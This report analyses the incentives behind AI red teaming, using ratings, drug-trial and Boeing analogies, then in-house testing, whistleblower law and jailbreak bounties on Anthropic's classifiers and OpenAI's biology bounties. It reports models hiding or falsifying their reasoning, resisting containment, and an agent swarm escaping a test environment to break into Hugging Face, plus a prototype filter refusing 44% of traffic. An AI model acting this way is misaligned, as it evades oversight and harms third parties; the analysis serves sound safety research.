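Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general change in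 the economy or in the quality of borrowers can't explain the rise.

Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The increase occurred only for bonds that probably brought the agency higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If AI red teams behave similarly, outsiders should worry most about contracts with a tester's largest client and about results that could narrowly decide whether a model is released or delayed. A small testing firm may have only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt it far more than losing one bond issuer would hurt a rating agency.

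The switch was not randomly assigned, and the comparison does not show which set of ratings was more accurate, because Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh when investors paid. Investors are not neutral either. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors face rules that make low-rated bonds expensive to hold, so a generous rating lets them earn more without breaking the rules. Charging the users of AI red-team reports could create a similar problem, because a company that has already built its product on a model may want the testers to find nothing as much as the developer does.

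Jiang and colleagues could detect a bias of a fifth of a rating category because two agencies had graded the same bonds on comparable scales. A bias that small would be invisible in red teaming, because if one developer's contractor reports no jailbreaks and another's reports six, the difference could come from the models, the instructions, the access or the testers.

### Sound trials and missing ones

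Drug trials have more safeguards than audits or ratings: random assignment of patients, a comparison group and, often, doctors who don't know which patient got which drug. Industry-sponsored trials still tend to report more favourable results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the evidence on this for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical research. The review drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

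According to Medical Xpress (2017), industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report results that favoured the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checklists for judging a trial's risk of bias could not account for the difference, so someone who checked only each trial's methods would have missed it.

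This comparison can't establish that the money caused the better results, because companies may pay to test drugs that they already have reason to think are good. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs in the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

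Most of that gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and it shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Oostrom found no sign in the recorded features of the trials that sponsors had picked favourable doses, patients or trial lengths. In the terms used for red teaming, the problem was mainly a low r for unwelcome results. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials registered in advance. Other norms about openness were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

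Of the four sets of studies, this one applies most directly to AI, because the problem it describes can occur even when the testers are honest. A developer can leave an unwelcome red-team exercise out of its safety report, just as a drug company can leave a trial unpublished. The omission is easier to detect in medicine, because trial registries and regulators' files contain unpublished studies, and a pill stays the same for decades, which gives other people time to test it. AI developers generally have no duty to register a red-team exercise before it starts, and they may replace the model before an outsider can repeat the work.

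Mixed funding might reduce the bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those with a mixture of funders. This is only a correlation, though, and public funders may simply prefer to fund trials whose outcome is less certain.

### Bias without intent

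Experts who testify in court usually work for one side, and their opinions tend to favour it. This could be because lawyers choose experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that patterns in real cases cannot show whether this is the reason, since lawyers don't hire at random.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which lawyers did not choose the experts. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard instruments for assessing how dangerous an offender is, in return for some paid work later. Three weeks after the training, 108 of them came back to score case files. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes, claiming to work for the prosecution with half of them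 and for the defence with the other half. The case was invented, and all the experts scored the same offenders.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average on the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy, than those who thought they were working for the defence, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. Only four of the 108 participants guessed that the case was a sham.

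The bias was weaker on the second instrument, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not everyone showed the bias. The experts who showed it seem not to have realised. When the researchers later sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which evaluators likewise saw more bias in colleagues than in themselves, and relied on willpower and introspection to correct it.

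Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in the field, many of them students, to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant got a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the alleged victim did. A structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also report that two earlier teams used the same letters and case materials, and only one found the bias.

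The bias is therefore probably real, but its size seems to vary a good deal with the task. Neither experiment can isolate the effect of payment, because the hiring side also briefed the experts. A friendly conversation or a one-sided letter may have influenced them more than the fee did.

AI red teamers get briefings too, and their work depends heavily on judgement. They decide which odd response to follow up, when to give up on an idea and whether a half-successful attack counts. They have no manual like the one for the Static-99 to help them decide whether split-up tasks, such as those Trajectory Labs used on Claude Fable 5.1, count as a break. A tester who has spent two weeks talking to the developer's engineers could sincerely judge a borderline case in the developer's favour. The right to publish would not help, because the tester would publish the same mistaken judgement. A tester working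 for a rival company may have the opposite bias and see serious flaws in outputs that a neutral expert would ignore.

### When the maker's own employees certify

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers in the United States. The agency lacks the staff to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf but are paid by the company. It did this at Boeing for the 737 MAX, which it certified in 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

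In a 2020 report, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an unexpected MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

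A single disaster can't show how often delegation fails. American airliners had a very good safety record under similar arrangements, and employees who know a design well may be better at finding its faults than any outsider. A Boeing pilot ran into the danger years before the first crash, but the information stayed inside the company, so the FAA was unlikely to hear of it.

AI companies rely on their own staff for testing at least as heavily as Boeing did, with fewer outside checks. Boeing's employees had formal duties to a regulator that set detailed design standards and could ground the aircraft, but an employee who red-teams a chatbot usually answers only to the employer. Investigators could also recover the flight recorders and trace both crashes to the same software. If a criminal gets help from an AI model, investigators may never learn which model it was, or whether a tester had seen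 it give similar help before.

### What reputation and liability can do

People who defend paid testers often argue that a tester's reputation is its main asset, and that no single client is worth losing it for. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, which partly supports this argument. Standard & Poor's did not raise its ratings across the board in 1974. This would be consistent with the agency protecting its reputation where it had less to gain from raising ratings, although Jiang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

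But a reputation for rigour wins business only from clients who want rigour. Factories in Gujarat wanted clean reports, so auditors could also win business by being known as lenient. AI developers may prefer rigorous testers, because they want to find flaws before attackers do or because their own customers demand it. When they don't, a reputation for rigour makes it harder for a tester to get hired. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

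Having few competitors might help, since a large, well-known firm has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues find this plausible but say recent American experience suggests it is not enough without a regulator. Critics of the rating agencies similarly argue in *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) that charging issuers distorts ratings to the extent that the agencies do not fear for their reputations or expect penalties.

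Penalties have the same weakness when detection is unlikely. Gujarat had always been able to strike off dishonest auditors, but it had little means of identifying them before the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages, which gave staff more to lose, reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The possibility of losses on that scale had not led the company to share what it knew.

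For AI red teams, these pressures probably discourage hiding flaws more than they discourage weak searches. A tester who hides a jailbreak leaves transcripts and messages that a colleague could leak or a court could demand. A tester who searched half-heartedly has no finding to hide, and if someone else later discovers the flaw, can say that it was outside the agreed scope, that the developer has since changed the model, or that no search finds everything. Outsiders can seldom prove otherwise.

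## Relying on the developer's own staff

AI developers do most of their red teaming with their own employees, who can look for problems in ways that outsiders can't. An employee can attack a model months before its launch with the safeguards switched off, and can go through the training records to find out why it misbehaved. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Korbak had been investigating why the written reasoning of the company's Astra-class models had become less useful for monitoring them. Someone with an ordinary account might have noticed the decline but could hardly have traced its cause.

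Employees can also keep testing after a contractor's hours have run out. They can return to an attack that nearly succeeded, try it on the next version and check whether earlier fixes still work. Their deep access gives them a high λ in the stopping rule, where λ is the hourly rate of finding a flaw that exists. Finding a flaw before launch is also very valuable to their employer, because otherwise customers or attackers might find it first, or it might lead to a court case.

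### Hard private search and weak public reporting

A developer benefits from finding a flaw mainly because it can then repair it, which it can do without telling anyone. Publishing an unrepaired flaw may drive away customers, attract regulators and help attackers. The developer may therefore want both a high detection probability (d) and a low reporting probability (r).

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 systems have a flaw. If staff find it in 270 and repair 200 of those before launch, 70 systems launch with a flaw the staff know about, perhaps because a repair would take months, and 30 launch with one they missed. If the developers disclose the 70, the other 930 get clean reports, and about 3% of those are flawed. If the developers disclose nothing, all 1,000 get clean reports and 10% are flawed.

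The drop from the original 30% to 10% comes entirely from the repairs. A reader who knew these figures would put the chance of a flaw at 10% without opening the report, since every system gets a clean one. An outsider can reasonably trust a product more because its developer has a strong internal red team, but still learn almost nothing from the statement that the team found no flaw. The 70 are also unlikely to be trivial, because flaws tend to stay unrepaired when the repair is expensive or nobody knows how to do it.

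### What the threat of lawsuits does

The risk of being sued gives a developer more reason to look for flaws it can fix and less reason to look for flaws it can't. In American courts, people who sue a company can demand its internal documents, and a jury may award far more in damages if those documents show that staff knew of the danger.

In a hypothetical case, a developer would pay $10 million in claims for a flaw that nobody at the company knew about, nothing for one that staff found and repaired, and $40 million for one that staff found but the company launched anyway. Finding the flaw would then lower the expected claims only if the chance of a repair were above 75%. Below 75%, a developer set on launching would expect to pay less in claims if it didn't look. It could look and then cancel the launch, but it would lose the revenue.

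Not knowing about a flaw only partly protects a developer from liability. A court may still find it negligent for skipping tests that its competitors run. That risk sets a rough minimum for how thoroughly developers search, but gives them no reason to go far beyond it.

Lawsuits also affect what staff write down. Because a log of 1,000 clean hours helps the company's defence and a worried engineer's email hurts it, staff may document clean tests in detail but discuss alarming ones by phone. They may also report alarming tests through lawyers, since requests for legal advice are usually confidential. A company can be penalised for destroying records once a lawsuit is likely, but usually not for failing to create them. The next team can't look up a finding that exists only in someone's memory, and a director or auditor who asks for the test records will see mostly clean results.

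### Pay, careers and managers

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a red teamer gains from much the same things that benefit the company. This probably encourages red teamers to search for flaws privately and discourages them from reporting flaws publicly. Someone with $2 million of shares loses $40,000 if a published flaw cuts the company's value by 2%, but also benefits from finding a flaw in time to prevent a worse scandal. Someone who plans to sell soon has less incentive to search, since the flaw may not become public until after the sale.

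The threat of losing the shares altogether is far stronger. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose between nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned and his freedom to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few employees would risk that much money, and outsiders would not hear criticism from those who signed.

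Many safety researchers chose the work because the technology worries them, and some risk their careers to act on that worry. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. People like this may search harder and report more than their pay alone would predict.

The developer's own testers rarely decide what the public reads. A finding may have to pass from the tester to a team leader, then to whoever drafts the system card, and then through a final review. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each of these three steps, r, the chance that it reaches the public, is only 51%. People may drop a finding in good faith because they think it is too minor, too uncertain or too useful to attackers.

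### Testing against a launch date

A launch date can force staff to stop testing long before they would choose to. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days for o3, then a new model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that they sometimes had less than a week, and quotes a current tester who called this reckless.

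People involved in the testing also described it as less thorough and short of resources. OpenAI had promised to check for dangerous biological skills by fine-tuning its models, or giving them extra training, to see what someone determined to misuse them could get out of them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the practice of testing checkpoints, intermediate versions that the company goes on developing.

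OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No standard required OpenAI to fine-tune models for testing. The company said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

The reply has some merit, because an automated attack can make more attempts in an afternoon than a person could in months. But if 26 weeks of testing gave a 98% chance of finding an existing flaw, one week at the same rate would give only 14%. Automation would have to make that week 26 times as productive to restore the 98% chance. It might achieve that for flaws that show up in a single prompt and answer. It would probably help less with flaws that a tester discovers by studying a strange result for two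 weeks, or with fine-tuning experiments that need specially made data. Outsiders also had only OpenAI's assurance that training after the checkpoints had changed nothing important.

The figures developers published in 2026 are hard to compare with these. The hours Anthropic gave for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are hours of attack, much of it by outsiders, not the time between finishing a model and launching it. Release dates offer a rough check on that time. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 by about three months, so Anthropic can't have tested it for six months unless testing began before Fable 5 was out. A modest revision may need less testing than a new model, though. Kalkar and colleagues note that outside evaluators have also faced very short deadlines.

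### Staff who doubt their own models

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether their companies should launch their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

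An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. The spokesperson cited delays in training a recent model to allow for more security as an example.

Mills's sources are unnamed and chose to talk, so we can't tell from the article what share of staff agree with them. It does suggest that internal testing finds serious problems. The models were still unreleased, which is some evidence that commercial pressure had not simply overridden the staff. But outsiders heard about the problems from a journalist, and would have learned little about them from the system cards for the released models.

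Researchers have long monitored models by reading the step-by-step reasoning the models write before answering. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a misleading version of it. This could lower d for every internal team, because staff who rely on the reasoning may in good faith report finding nothing while the model misbehaves.

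### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. About a month after METR's report, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

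The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and the company answered the next day. It said that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

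Each of the three gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was still working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says that he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
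- Wang says the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to the news site The Information.

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals need not lower r. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a developer that can't trust its staff to keep them may show outside evaluators less. Enforcing the rules could even raise r in the long run by making management more comfortable with letting staff talk to evaluators, but only if staff know what the rules are. OpenAI has not published what the three did wrong, so a colleague who reads only the public statements can't tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid some that the company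 would have allowed.

The researchers' account implies a larger fall. An investigator such as METR depends on employees to explain the records and suggest where to look. If OpenAI fired METR's main contact for being too open, his successor will probably answer METR's questions but volunteer little. Findings would be less likely to reach outsiders, and METR would be less likely to find flaws itself. With a 30% prior chance of a flaw and a 0.9 chance of detecting it (d), a drop in the chance of reporting it (r) from 0.8 to 0.5 would raise the chance of a flaw after a null result from 11% to 19%.

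The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests, because a rule about sensitive information can cover the conversations through which a safety finding reaches an evaluator. OpenAI could sincerely say that it punished a breach of the rules, and Korbak that it punished him for talking to METR. The value of r depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on which side is right. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but fear is a natural reaction to three sudden dismissals. Some staff were still willing to talk, since Mills found her sources at OpenAI and Anthropic less than two months later. But they spoke anonymously, which an employee assigned to work with an evaluator can't do.

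### A separate line to the board

One remedy is to have red teamers report directly to the board, or to a risk officer who answers to it, so that their findings don't pass through the managers responsible for the launch. Directors would be more likely to hear of serious flaws and could delay a release. They would still have little reason to tell the public, because they owe their duties to the same company.

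A reporting line to the board also has to protect the people who use it. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. According to *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, Aschenbrenner said the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for a memo about security that he had sent to board members. If his account is accurate, he was fired rather than warned because he had gone to the board.

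Outsiders can check whether a company has promised a separate reporting line, but they can't easily check whether anyone uses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 AI companies set out how they manage catastrophic risks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The documents also left unclear who could make or veto the final decisions. Companies may do more or less than these documents describe.

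### Reviewers whose job is to disagree

A company can also pay someone to argue against its own null results. This reviewer could ask which attacks the team never tried, or why it classed ten successful attacks as permitted behaviour. The role gives at least one employee a reason to want flaws to be found. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so a reviewer there would have many gaps to ask about.

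Assigning an employee to argue against the team's findings works only if that reviewer's pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. Even then, colleagues may discount the objections because raising them is the reviewer's job. A company could let outsiders judge the result by publishing the reviewer's strongest remaining objection, unedited, beside the main finding. An organisation chart that includes a reviewer is much weaker evidence, since the reviewer may have agreed with everything or lost every argument.

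### Whistleblower protection

An employee who wants to speak freely can resign. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate then backed the same bill. But an employee can resign only once, and each resignation leaves the company with one fewer skilled person looking for problems.

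Ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but many of the AI risks that worried staff weren't illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

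Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most in-house red teamers should therefore qualify, but a contractor, or an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem, may not.

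SB 53 also protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't protect reports to evaluators or journalists, so it would probably not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR. Most jailbreaks also fall well short of its danger threshold. The law is more useful against an outright lie, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A red teamer who knew that a published "none found" concealed a catastrophic flaw would have clear grounds to go to the attorney general.

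Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. SB 53 helps somewhat in the cases it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

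Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports and regularly update their directors on them, so the law creates a limited version of the separate line to the board. Breaking its own published safety framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports under the law. Outsiders will then have a public count for the first time, but a year without reports could mean either that staff saw nothing serious or that they were afraid to report what they saw.

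## Paying outsiders for each flaw they find

AI companies pay their own testers a salary whether or not they find anything. A bug bounty pays outsiders only for flaws that meet its rules, and a contest does the same but sets a deadline. Outsiders who find nothing have worked for free, so they have a reason to find flaws, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who kept their clients by finding nothing. To get paid, outsiders also have to report the flaw to the developer, who usually decides whether anyone else hears about it.

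### What an unclaimed prize measures

An unclaimed prize can be evidence about a system's security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. To measure it, a company offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one reported. Once the reports stop, the company can say that breaking its system costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could find a flaw for less would have done so and kept the difference. Schechter's early example is RSA, a security company that offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system.

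A high fixed reward overpays for easy flaws, so Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) analyses this scheme as an auction in which the reward rises until someone claims it, then returns to its starting level.

A prize can go unclaimed even when a flaw would cost much less than the prize to find. Under the stopping rule from earlier in the report, a hunter stops once their belief that a flaw exists falls to c/(λB), where B is now the prize. Suppose, as before, that an hour's search costs $100 (c) and has about a 1% chance of finding an existing flaw (λ), so that such a flaw costs $10,000 to find on average. With a $25,000 prize, the threshold is 40%, so someone who puts the chance of a flaw at 30% won't look. The prize would go unclaimed even if a flaw existed, and the company would wrongly conclude that a break costs at least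 $25,000.

With the same figures, the top prizes AI companies have offered in the programmes described below would have these effects. The last row shows a larger prize for comparison.

| Prize | Belief at which searching stops paying | Hours searched | Chance of a flaw if nobody claims the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 67% | 0 | 30% |
| $25,000 | 40% | 0 | 30% |
| $35,000 | 29% | 7 | 29% |
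| $50,000 | 20% | 54 | 20% |
| $100,000 | 10% | 135 | 10% |

The hours are the combined total for all hunters with the same costs and skill. If ten such hunters compete for the $100,000 and can see that no one has claimed it, each hour that any of them searches without success makes all ten less confident that a flaw exists, and they give up after about 14 hours each. Adding more similar hunters ends the search sooner but still leaves a 10% chance of a flaw. Hunters who are more skilled or whose time costs less reduce that chance. For example, someone whose time costs $20 an hour would search for about 160 hours for a $25,000 prize and leave an 8% chance.

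*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) describes Rainer Böhme's argument that tradable contracts measure security better than markets for flaws do. One contract pays out if nobody finds a vulnerability in a program by a set date, and another pays out if somebody does. Their prices would show how likely traders collectively think a discovery is. But traders expect a discovery only if they think someone will search, so a badly flawed system that nobody tries to attack could look as safe as a sound one.

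### Anthropic's bounties on its classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for a series of bounties on its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first, which tested a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They had two months to find a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

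No hunter got all ten, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the hunters spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. The estimate works out to about 26 hours per active hunter, at roughly $20 an hour.

In the table above, a $15,000 prize attracts no searching, so these hunters must have valued their time less, rated their chances higher, or had other motives, such as curiosity or reputation. Their effort is good evidence that the prototype had no easy-to-find universal jailbreak. It is weaker evidence against a flaw that would take a specialist several hundred hours to find, because 183 people who each spend 26 hours will often try the same things.

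The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the filters, so they did not count it against the filters. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

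In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. A five-day challenge would have ended with a null result.

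An open crowd seems to have found what a selected group had missed, but Anthropic had changed much more than the crowd:

- The challenge apparently used the improved classifiers, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Filters that block much less are probably easier to get past.
- The eight questions all concerned chemical weapons, whereas the ten in the bounty covered four fields.
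- An automated grader told entrants straight away whether an answer was detailed enough. For most of the bounty, hunters got feedback on one submission and could then try once more.
- The prizes were different. Two days into the challenge, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

The total hours were similar, so extra effort probably doesn't explain the different outcome, but any of the other changes could. The earlier null result was evidence about the prototype, and readers had little reason to extend it to the version that Anthropic could sell.

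Anthropic announced a follow-up on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, raising the top prize to $25,000 and later to $35,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the results for four versions of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count a flaw as high-risk if one attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The last column counts attacks that did so for all eight.

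| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws found | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The bounty on the two-stage classifier offered a $35,000 prize and drew more than half a million attempts, but turned up no universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The 2026 bounty on Claude Fable 5 may be a similar case, because a serious jailbreak surfaced soon after the launch.

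Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* emphasises that no red teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the production version. Bounty hunters made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. If this version were exactly as weak as the last generation, which yielded four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, there would still be a 32% chance of finding none. This calculation treats all attempts as equally promising, which they aren't, and ignores that Anthropic had replaced half the questions and given hunters better guidance between the two tests. Still, the bounty alone is only modest evidence that the new version is stronger.

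Anthropic also changed what it paid for. In the first bounty, hunters qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, and Sharma and colleagues concede that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer, raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for narrower ones. Hunters now have more reason to look for the most dangerous flaws, but less reason to report lesser ones they find.

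### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks that get dangerous biological information out of its models. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack ChatGPT agent in July, and a bounty for GPT-5 followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all ten of its questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

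The next model's rules were narrower in some ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding agent. Someone who needed two prompts, or who could break the model only on the ChatGPT website, would not have qualified for the main prize, though OpenAI could choose to give a smaller one.

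In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made this bounty a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. In the example above, the increase would lengthen the search from zero to 54 hours and leave a 20% chance of a flaw. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a $200,000 prize.

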